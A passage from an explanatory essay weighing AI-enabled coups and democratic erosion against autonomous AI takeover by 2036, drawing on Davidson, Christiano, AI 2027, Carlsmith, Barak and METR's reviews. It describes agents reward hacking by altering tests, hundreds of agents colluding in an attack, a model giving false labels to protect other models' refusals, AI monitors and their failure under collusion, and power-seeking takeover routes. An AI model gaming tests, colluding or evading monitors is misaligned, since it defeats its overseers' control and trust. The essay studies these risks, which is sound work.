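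The two differ in how much harm AI would add. A coup by robot soldiers could not happen without AI, but erosion has happened many times without it, so AI would add only the harm of making erosion faster, deeper or harder to reverse.

Erosion alone is also a slow way to gain absolute power in the United States. A constitutional amendment normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and approval by three quarters of the states, and senators serve six-year terms. Davidson describes two possible shortcuts. A leader could press the courts to accept an unlawful change, as Venezuela's government did when it set up a new legislature, or use the power gained through erosion to prepare a military coup.

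AI could help erode democracy in undramatic ways. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff, and Forethought warns that cheap AI labour could let a leader use them selectively against opponents. AI loyal to the leader could replace independent officials, which would be especially damaging in an electoral commission. If governments raised most of their revenue from AI companies, they would depend less on taxing citizens and might become less accountable to them, as has often happened in countries rich in oil or minerals.

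In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson said that today's AI systems could already do a great deal of surveillance and online censorship. The platform in Mali supports his claim.

| Harm | AI it requires | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance and censorship | Today's systems | Access to data, and police who act on it |
| Selective use of the law against opponents | Today's systems for much of the work | Courts that allow it |
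| A coup supported by a limited drone force | Somewhat better systems | A reason for the regular army to stand aside |
| A coup by obedient robot soldiers | AI and robots that match soldiers | An army that buys them and lets one person command them |
| A coup through hidden loyalties | AI that does most AI research | Failed audits and wide military use |
| Rule without any need for workers | AI and robots that can do nearly all jobs | Control of those systems by one person or a small group |

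Harms that need only today's systems could occur at any time in the next decade, and the people most exposed to them already live under authoritarian governments. Davidson thinks there is a very large risk that the leaders of China and Russia will use AI to make their control permanent, because those leaders have already removed most of the obstacles. The two countries have more than 1.5 billion people. But he expects this "in the fullness of time", which may be well after 2036.

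### Historical base rates

Coups have been common enough to support the claim that some leaders will seize power if they get the chance. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or more than three a year. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there had been about 400 attempts, so roughly half succeeded. If the world had 150 countries on average during that period, a typical country had about a 2% chance of a successful coup each year, or about one in five over a decade.

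The worldwide average coup rate would be far too high for the United States. Most coups took place in countries that were not full democracies, and coups have become less common in recent decades. Davidson's estimate for the United States without AI is around 2% over thirty years, or about 0.07% a year, which is about a thirtieth of the worldwide average.

People will probably still want to stage coups in an age of advanced AI, because the desire for power does not depend on technology. Past success rates are a less reliable guide. Plotters tend to act when they expect to win, so a 50% success rate mostly reflects attempts made when the odds looked good. They also needed human soldiers, whom AI might replace. The report argues that this could bring coups to democracies that used to be safe from them, but we cannot estimate how often from historical rates.

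There is much less precedent for coups by companies. An American fruit company once arranged a military coup in a poor country where it did business. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. Unlike a future AI company, an arms manufacturer has to rely on soldiers to use what it makes, and it usually has competitors that also supply the army.

States have carried out far larger mass killings than small groups have. Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews in the Holocaust. The deadliest terrorist attack, on 11 September 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, about one two-thousandth as many. These are extreme cases rather than totals, and rebel armies and militias have killed far more people than terrorists have. Still, few other groups could match states' armies, police forces, prisons and records of where people live.

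States will keep these advantages, and AI can make each of them more effective. The gap could narrow if AI helped a small group make a weapon that kills millions. This comparison between states and other groups of people is a good reason to expect more harm from powerful actors than from lone criminals. It cannot show that powerful actors are more dangerous than autonomous AI, which has no comparable history.

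### Davidson's estimates

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, in an episode that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next thirty years. Ignoring AI, he put the risk there from existing political trends at about 2%. He gave no figure for the next five years, saying only "I think there's a risk". He was concerned about that period only because AI might take over AI research. He could imagine that happening within three years, a few people controlling superintelligent AI a year later, and a seizure of power a year after that.

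These numbers are guesses. Davidson declined to give 80,000 Hours a percentage because any number would be made up, though he was not confident enough to put the risk below 1%. He told AXRP 10%, with no time limit, and called the figure "very made up". To explain it, he supposed that a coup required two uncertain steps, each with a 40% chance, but that would give 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either the government or a company. If each route had a 10% chance and the routes were independent, the total would be 19%.

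If the risk were constant from year to year, a 10% chance over thirty years would mean about 3.5% over ten, including roughly 0.7% unrelated to AI. Davidson instead expects the risk to rise as AI takes over important work, then fall if the systems in place by then are built to preserve a balance of power. The ten-year chance would be nearly 9% if all eight percentage points that AI adds fell within the coming decade, and below 1% if they all fell later. The estimate for 2036 therefore depends mainly on when AI can replace researchers and soldiers.

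Even a 9% chance of a coup would not make powerful people the greater danger. Davidson gives AI takeover about the same probability and ranks it as the more important risk, although he thinks additional work on coup risk would do more good because so few people are working on it. Many researchers have assumed that an AI takeover would be worse than a coup, since a human ruler might still build a future that people value, but Davidson considers that question more complicated.

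People have some advantages over AI in seizing power. They can hold public office, set up companies and order an army to buy weapons, while an AI would have to work through somebody who can. These advantages make a coup easier to start, but we can't infer from them how often people will try. The argument that powerful people will do more harm by 2036 is stronger for surveillance, repression and war than for coups, because rulers already do all three and can use existing AI.

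## The argument that AI acting on its own is the greater danger

An AI takeover would not need an ambitious president or chief executive. People who expect one think that ordinary commercial training could produce AI systems that seize power although nobody asked them to. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training rewards AI systems for measured success rather than for the help people intended.
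2. More capable agents find more ways to raise the measure without giving that help.
3. Power is useful for most goals, including a high score.
4. Companies hand agents more and more work and access.
5. Automated AI research could produce agents too capable for people to control within years.

If all five premises are true, some agents will eventually have a reason to take control and the means to do it. The evidence is fairly good for the premises about rewards and access, but much weaker for the one about power.

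### From high scores to power

Developers cannot measure helpfulness directly, so they train a model on what they can measure, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so a coding agent that passes by altering the tests will alter tests more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. When OpenAI investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it found that its own training had reinforced complex forms of cheating.

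A more capable agent finds flaws in a test that a weaker one would miss, but developers can use the same agent to find and repair those flaws first. The July attack suggests that agents are finding them before developers do. The fall in flagged misbehaviour between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers can catch up, unless Astra had merely learned to recognise tests.

The idea that agents with very different aims have reason to seek power is older than today's AI, and philosophers call it instrumental convergence. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any aim. For example, an agent that wants a high score would do better if it controlled the computer that does the scoring, and better still if nobody could switch that computer off.

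But agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. A taxi driver would finish his rounds sooner if he controlled the city's traffic lights, but he does not try to take control of them, because he would probably fail and he only wants to get through the day. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its present task has little use for lasting control. The argument therefore also depends on some agents caring about results far enough ahead and thinking an attempt to gain control is worth the risk. Training on tasks that last for months could produce such agents, since extra resources are more useful and interruptions more damaging on longer tasks.

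Companies are giving agents more to do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business, which somewhat supports the claim that companies are delegating more to agents. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

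If the argument is right, an AI takeover could do more harm than a coup because it would not stop at one country's borders and no election or ruler's death would end it. It would also not require a person with both the office and the wish to seize power. A tendency that training produced by accident would be present in every copy of the model.

### Christiano's forecast

The premise about automated research is the argument's reason for expecting the danger within the next decade. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, they can build better AI researchers, which can then build even better ones. A rapid version of this process, called an intelligence explosion, could produce superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, before anyone has learned to control it.

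Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI, told an audience in Toronto on 9 November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026). Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in autumn 2026 but gives his forecasts as a private citizen. He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible.

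A week later, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three at the current pace. These figures are consistent with the earlier estimate of 50% over three years, which is about 21% a year at a constant hazard rate. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, a risk above 10% without those precautions implies a more than 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists.

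He argues that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which may give them goals that conflict with human control. He thinks no current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the hope is that AI systems will find a better one during the intelligence explosion. He also doubts that companies would notice a problem in time.

Weak security makes it harder for AI companies to slow down. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If a company paused for safety, a rival state could steal its models or methods and race ahead. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take at least some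 months.

Christiano has changed his view of when AI will match people more than his view of what will happen afterward. Fortune (2023) reported that he already spoke of up to a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI. Patel's notes to an earlier *Paul Christiano* episode give his timelines then as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now cites two recent developments: hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in about a month, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

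Christiano's estimates are also unstable. In September 2026 he put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Two months later he put the one-year risk at about 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is far less worried. Even assuming rapid progress, its median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. The two forecasts cover different events, because a takeover might leave most people alive, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Christiano knows the technology better than most of the panel, and he has spent his career on this particular danger.

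### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, presents the argument as a story about a fictional American company. The company trains a series of AI models, each of which helps build and align the next. During 2027 the models take over the company's coding and then its research, working so fast that the staff can no longer follow what they do. The fourth model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the company finds evidence of this when a Chinese competitor is only a few months behind.

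The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on, and Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals. The successor wins the trust of government and business, and within a few years AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company returns to a model whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the superintelligence.

The story adds to the bare argument by explaining why people might see the danger and continue anyway. Each side fears that the other will win if it stops. The story also explains how software gets power in the physical world, with people handing it over in return for scientific advances and military strength. A detailed story can seem more likely than it is, though. This one requires research to speed up sharply, the misalignment to survive into the next model, managers to ignore a warning, and a government to trust the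 result, and all of these together are less likely than any one of them.

The team now thinks the scenario's timing was about right, after a year of doubting it. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made only slight changes. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that real progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

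Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast sharply on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

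The main cause was one estimate by METR. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November.

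A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but the estimate behind it is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. With the same 80% share, AI's own contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5. Outsiders cannot narrow the range, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help its competitors.

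### Carlsmith's calculation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070. He divided the route to catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. He considered systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their situation well enough to see what power would bring them, and outdo the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion.

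The first column of numbers contains Carlsmith's estimates. The other two change only the third and fifth steps, by 15 percentage points each.

| Step, given all the steps above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Two steps lower | Two steps higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
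| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Humanity as a whole permanently loses power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 2.0% | 9.7% |

Carlsmith's six estimates multiply to about 5% (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Lowering both of the 40% estimates by 15 points gives 2.0%, and raising both by 15 points gives 9.7%. Few people could say with confidence whether the right figure for either step is 25% or 55%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%.

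Lesser disasters are more likely on the same estimates. The first four steps give a 13.5% chance that power-seeking AI does over a trillion dollars of damage. A trillion dollars is ten times the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe. Someone who doubts that AI could permanently defeat humanity may still expect it to do a great deal of harm.

A figure for 2036 depends on how the risk is spread over time. At a constant hazard rate, 5.1% by the end of 2070 becomes about 1.2% for the ten years from the end of 2026. If such systems instead have a 90% chance of arriving early in the decade, and Carlsmith's other five figures stay the same, the result is 7.1%, about six times as high. That figure should probably be somewhat lower, because companies would still need time to put the systems to use and a takeover might take years. Even so, when the systems arrive affects the estimate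 more than the changes to the two steps in the table.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps has a known bias. People seldom give any step 98% or 99%, so adding steps tends to lower the product whatever the subject. They also forget to account for what they would have learned from the earlier steps. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, the world would have failed to prevent something very serious, so 40% for the next step might be too low. Or governments might react so strongly to the damage that 40% is too high. The calculation is most useful for letting two people compare their estimates and see which step they disagree about.

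### Bounded misalignment

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, disagrees most usefully with the pessimists about the third step, the difficulty of building safe systems. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), published in July, he finds the AI 2027 scenario more realistic than stories in which an AI suddenly becomes all-powerful, and he cannot fully rule it out. But he thinks the scenario has become less likely, because current models show what he calls "bounded misalignment".

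Barak means that a model's failures are related to the task it was given. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but miss its purpose, or push so hard to finish that it ignores limits any user would want. It does not usually pretend to do the task while pursuing an unrelated goal of its own. Barak also does not think that models lack the ability to plan. The summarised reasoning of an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry ran to 125 pages.

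If Barak is right, developers can use AI to monitor AI, because a model doing a task and a model checking it have different instructions and so will not both follow the same hidden agenda. Each added monitor would then catch more failures. If each monitor misses 40% of bad actions and their mistakes are independent, five monitors would together miss about 1% (0.4⁵). Adding monitors would not help if they were all colluding with the agent.

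The July attack only partly fits this view. The agents' aim was closely tied to their task, as bounded misalignment predicts, but hundreds of agents with separate tasks still cooperated. Even someone who rejects Cotra's reading of the attack can conclude that giving agents separate instructions does not reliably prevent them from colluding.

Claude Mythos Preview gave false labels that protected other models' refusals. This is even closer to the behaviour that Barak thinks models mostly lack, because protecting refusals had nothing to do with labelling accurately. But a clearer definition removed most of the false labels, so they are not good evidence of a lasting secret plan.

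Defenders of the takeover argument can also reply that it doesn't require agents to have a goal unrelated to their tasks. If training teaches agents to want high scores, copies of a model working on different tasks would all gain from controlling how people score them. Each failure would look specific to its task until the agents were strong enough to take over the scoring altogether.

Barak concedes that even bounded misalignment could do extreme harm when AI systems develop their successors, because the misalignment will probably either grow or shrink with each generation. If it grew by 20% each time, it would be about six times as large after ten generations. If it shrank by 20%, about a tenth would remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with effort and money, without new discoveries, but he says that this remains to be seen. "Bounded misalignment" fairly describes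 most failures so far, but Barak does not claim that the misalignment of more capable systems will stay bounded.

### Low risk because of limited ability

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic later rated the risk "low", and its *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in everything it did and nobody knew.

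METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. But they gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring looked weaker in examples that Anthropic left out of the public version than in the published evidence.

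The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check its claims against the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut what they wrote, but it removed nothing and they changed no conclusions, so their criticism of the company is more credible than if it had edited the review.

A model can get a low risk rating because it is unwilling to take power or because it is unable to. For a ten-year forecast, the reason matters more than the rating. Unwillingness might carry over to the model's successors if developers keep training them in the same way, but inability disappears as models become more capable, and every AI company is trying to make its models more capable.

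To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 2% chance of being able to carry out a takeover, a 10% chance of wanting to if it can, and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.06%. If only the first figure rises to 80%, as might be right for a model of the early 2030s, the risk becomes 2.4%, forty times as high. Developers would have to improve alignment and safeguards by a combined factor of forty to bring it back to 0.06%. METR's verdict concerns models that existed in July 2026, so it is compatible with the risk rising or staying low.

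The protection that comes from limited ability may already be weakening. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

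In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control. A ten-year forecast has to cover systems that nobody has built yet, trained by methods that AI systems may themselves invent. The takeover argument gives reasons to expect those systems to be more dangerous than today's, but the evidence on current models isn't enough to determine whether the chance of a takeover by 2036 is nearer to 1% or to 50%.

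## Which danger comes first, and how each affects the other

Powerful people may be the greater danger at first, because they already have armies, police forces and AI. An AI takeover would require systems that nobody has built yet, but the danger could grow quickly once developers can build them. Which danger is greater over ten years depends on whether and when the danger of AI takeover becomes the larger one, and on whether a change in one danger also changes the other.

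### A model of two competing dangers

A simple model gives each danger its own hazard rate for each year. Adding these rates gives the cumulative hazard, H. If the rate changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral:

H = ∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt

Here h(t) is the hazard rate t years from now, and T is the length of the period. The probability that the event happens within the period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. This is a little less than H when H is small, so a cumulative hazard of 10% means a 9.5% probability.

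The rates in this example are invented, and they measure how often a catastrophe of some fixed size happens. The rate from misuse by powerful actors stays at 1% a year. The rate from autonomous AI starts at 0.2% a year and doubles either every two years or every four, so it matches the misuse rate after about 2.3 doublings. If it doubles every two years, its ten-year total is 0.002 × (2 / ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1), or about 18%.

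| Invented example, over ten years | Autonomous danger doubles every two years | Autonomous danger doubles every four years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rates cross after | 4.6 years | 9.3 years |
| Cumulative hazard from powerful actors | 10% | 10% |
| Cumulative hazard from autonomous AI | 18% | 5% |
| Chance that powerful actors cause the first catastrophe | 9% | 9% |
| Chance that autonomous AI causes the first catastrophe | 15% | 5% |
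| Chance of no catastrophe | 76% | 86% |

If the danger from autonomous AI doubles every two years, its yearly level passes that of powerful people in 2031, but its running total does not catch up until 2034. Powerful people are therefore the greater danger in a forecast of the totals that ends in 2033, and autonomous AI is the greater danger in one that ends in 2036. The ten-year totals are equal if the danger from autonomous AI doubles about every 2.6 years.

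The comparison also depends on the other assumptions. If the danger from autonomous AI doubles every four years but starts at 0.4%, its ten-year total rises to 11%, almost level with the danger from powerful people. That second danger may also grow, since coups become easier as AI becomes able to do soldiers' work. If it starts at 1% and doubles every four years, its ten-year total is 27%, well above the 18% for autonomous AI in the fast case.

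Nobody has measured how fast either danger is growing. Neither kind of catastrophe has happened, so there is no frequency to track, and the growing number of reports about misbehaving agents is a poor substitute. Researchers can measure how fast AI gains abilities, but the dangers could grow faster or slower than that, depending on how motives and safeguards change.

### Obedient and disobedient AI

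In the model, the two dangers are independent, so reducing one doesn't change the other. The clearest reason to doubt this is that a more obedient AI also serves a would-be dictator better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the inventors of one method, which trains an AI model on feedback from another, acknowledged that it would make "pernicious systems" easier to train. Many safety researchers want AI that people can correct after it is built, but whoever gains control of such a system can give it new aims.

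In the invented example, suppose better training halves the ten-year hazard from autonomous AI, from 18% to 9%, but raises the hazard from powerful actors from 10% to 15%. The combined hazard falls from 28% to 24%, so the training is worth having, but powerful actors become the greater danger.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish an AI that keeps the goals its operators have now from one that follows their goals as they change. The second kind would give more help to a president who turned to repression after a few years in office. The first kind might resist that change, but it would also resist correction if its developers had chosen the wrong goals. It would be especially bad if an AI obeyed well enough to carry out a plot but could not reliably recognise and refuse one.

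Unreliable AI is a poor tool for a coup, and Forethought expects that people would be less likely to attempt one with AI that was obviously misaligned. Hidden misalignment would not deter them. Plotters might seize power with AI that only seemed loyal and later lose power to it, so misuse would lead to an AI takeover.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty to one person would threaten the public in much the same way as a scheming AI, an analogy Forethought calls close. Either would appear to serve an army or a ministry while pursuing a different goal. A test that finds hidden goals could reduce both dangers, but training for obedience may reduce only the danger from scheming AI.

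### How a race raises both dangers

Competition between developers increases both dangers. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a country racing to build superintelligence risks being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of the AI. A race encourages developers to cut corners on safety, which makes loss of control more likely. It also speeds up military automation and leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis.

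War becomes more likely partly because governments can count an enemy's missiles but cannot accurately judge its AI. Each side may therefore overestimate its chances of winning. A government may also attack first if it thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, and in a crisis it could do so even if that belief is mistaken.

An AI race may not lead to war. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it would be extremely risky for either to attack the other's data centres. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

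A country that won the race to superintelligence would still face danger from powerful people. Katzke and Futerman (2025) note in *The Manhattan Trap* that Americans usually justify racing by arguing that a Chinese superintelligence would mean the victory of authoritarian rule. They reply that an American superintelligence would also give a few people extreme power, and that democracy would then depend on those people's goodwill and competence.

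Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore favour measures that slow the race, along with independent risk assessments and clearer legal liability for AI harms. They expect these to reduce both misuse and misalignment. But they think social conditions have more influence on misuse than on a sudden AI takeover. Strong courts can stop a president who needs officials to cooperate, but they could do little about an AI already able to overpower everyone.

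### Whether a human takeover would prevent an AI takeover

In an online exchange with its authors, readers of Forethought's coup report suggested that a successful coup could make an AI takeover less likely by ending the AI race. One reader argued that if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and also prevented one, it "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity", and work to prevent coups would make little sense.

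Suppose an AI takeover does 100 units of harm and a human takeover does 10. An extra human takeover then adds 10 units of harm, and prevents 100 if an AI takeover would otherwise have happened. Extra human takeovers therefore reduce the expected harm only if more than one in ten replaces an AI takeover. A chance of AI takeover above 10% is enough to meet this condition only if human takeovers replace AI takeovers and good outcomes in proportion to the chance of each.

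Finnveden, a co-author of the coup report, agreed that an AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, but not that the coup would be the main reason. A plotter would have to trust AI with seizing power, and could not easily use people to oversee it, since most people would oppose the plot. If the AI then handed power to the plotter, it was probably well aligned, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. If the chance of an AI takeover were 20%, but only one coup in 20 prevented one, extra coups would do harm, even though the reader's test implies they would help.

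Another participant doubted that a coup would reduce the remaining danger much, because competition with other countries could continue and a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place for as long as that was useful. The participant added that a world that had allowed a coup would probably also have neglected audits and computer security. Finnveden accepted that a coup would not reduce the danger by ending the race if the international race is close. He also pointed out that if AI systems are only using a ruler until they can replace him, calling the event a human takeover doesn't change the outcome.

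The assumption that a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover is disputed. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view that a human takeover would be worse, partly because people can be vengeful or sadistic and today's AI systems are mostly kind. That kindness is weak evidence, because an AI that had seized power would not be typical of today's systems. But if a human takeover were just as bad, replacing an AI takeover with a human one would gain nothing.

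The exchange gives forecasters little reason to treat the two dangers as alternatives. Someone plotting to seize power would probably take risks that also help a misaligned AI, such as teaching models to deceive auditors or carrying out plans they don't fully understand. A misaligned AI could gain influence by offering ambitious people help against their rivals. These links make the dangers more likely to occur together, at least until one side has won.

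### Restricting access or sharing it

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes a trade-off for governments and companies between controlling access to the strongest AI and sharing it widely. Restricting access makes it harder for terrorists and other malicious users to get dangerous AI, but it can give a few officials or executives a large advantage over everyone else.

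His answer varies with the danger. In cyber security he leans towards sharing, because AI can fix flaws and monitor systems for hospitals and city halls that cannot afford security staff. With biological weapons he sees restrictions as a way to gain time, since freely available models will eventually provide the same knowledge. Governments should use that time to improve vaccines, outbreak detection and the screening of DNA orders.

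Barak wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI too, so that they can keep governments in check. He does not want to rely on AI models refusing to help with a power grab. A model in a secret facility has too little information about the outside world to judge what it is part of, and he thinks it would be undemocratic for an AI to leak secrets on its own judgement. An AI auditor could read far more documents than a human one, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards.

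Barak also argues that public access with close monitoring can be safe. A North Korean intelligence officer may try using an American model if the worst it can do is refuse, but he will hesitate if using it could expose his plan. Monitoring deters users only when someone else runs the model, so it does not restrain the people most able to concentrate power.

The table shows how several measures would probably affect each danger. It draws on Barak, on Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, and on the replies to Forethought's readers.

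| Measure | Danger from autonomous AI | Danger from powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the race | Lower | Lower |
| Auditing models for hidden aims | Lower | Lower |
| Protecting models from theft and tampering | Lower | Lower |
| Training AI to be more obedient | Lower | Higher |
| Merging projects into one national project | Probably lower | Probably higher |
| Letting anyone download the strongest models | Unclear: more safety research, but less control over use | Unclear: less concentrated power, but more people able to misuse it |

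A pause in AI development could also reduce the danger from autonomous AI while increasing the danger from powerful people. It might give safety research time to catch up, but Barak warns that inspectors would need intrusive powers to enforce it, and those powers could become concentrated. A pause could also protect the leading companies from new rivals, much as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty favoured countries that had already tested a bomb.

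### Harm with many causes

Barak guesses that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, no single event or culprit will be responsible. He calls this outcome a "hot mess". In his example, voters blame AI for job losses, data centre construction slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government withdraws the best models from the public. China begins a secret project of its own, and eventually one country thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

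Powerful people would start that war, but terrorists, economic pressure and government panic would also have helped cause it. Misaligned AI would play a small part too, because the public would learn how capable the secret models are only when some of them acted without permission. Classifying the whole sequence as misuse would leave out most of its causes.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which are single overwhelming events, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. The model of competing hazards fits only decisive catastrophes, because a hazard rate can be defined only for an event with a date. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) similarly distinguishes linear from non-linear causes. An attack with a biological weapon follows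 a fairly direct path from attacker to victims. In a tightly connected system such as a supply chain, small failures can trigger one another and cause a collapse that none would have caused alone.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains how separate AI harms could make one another worse. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state. Repeated cyberattacks could use up the money and staff needed for other emergencies. Rich people might be able to protect themselves and so have less reason to act. False information could stop the public from agreeing on what the problem is. Each harm would then do more damage than it would in a society that could still respond well.

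Harm can't always be divided into shares between the two sources. Suppose a society can cope with ten units of AI harm a year and collapses if there is more. Powerful people cause six units and autonomous AI causes six. Removing either source would prevent the collapse, so by the usual test of what would have happened otherwise, each is responsible for all of it. The shares add up to 200%, and the question of which source caused most of the harm has no answer.

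Accumulated harm could also make a sudden seizure of power easier. Bales argues that an AI would need less ability and less tolerance for risk to take over a society that had already handed it important decisions and could no longer organise resistance. Rulers could exploit the same weakness. Control could also pass to AI without anyone seizing it, if companies and governments that delegated more decisions kept outcompeting those that delegated fewer.

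Bales claims only that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help society cope, and he mentions that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. He also writes about the coming decades rather than the next ten years. A count of harms that stops at the end of 2036 might therefore include early unemployment, fraud and cyberattacks but miss a later collapse they contributed to.

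## How far forecasts of AI harm can be trusted

Forecasts of the worst AI harms vary widely, and Christiano is far more worried than the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. People usually choose between forecasters by checking how their earlier forecasts turned out. This works well for elections, which are frequent and have clear results, but much less well for coups and takeovers.

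### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a place where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

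Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

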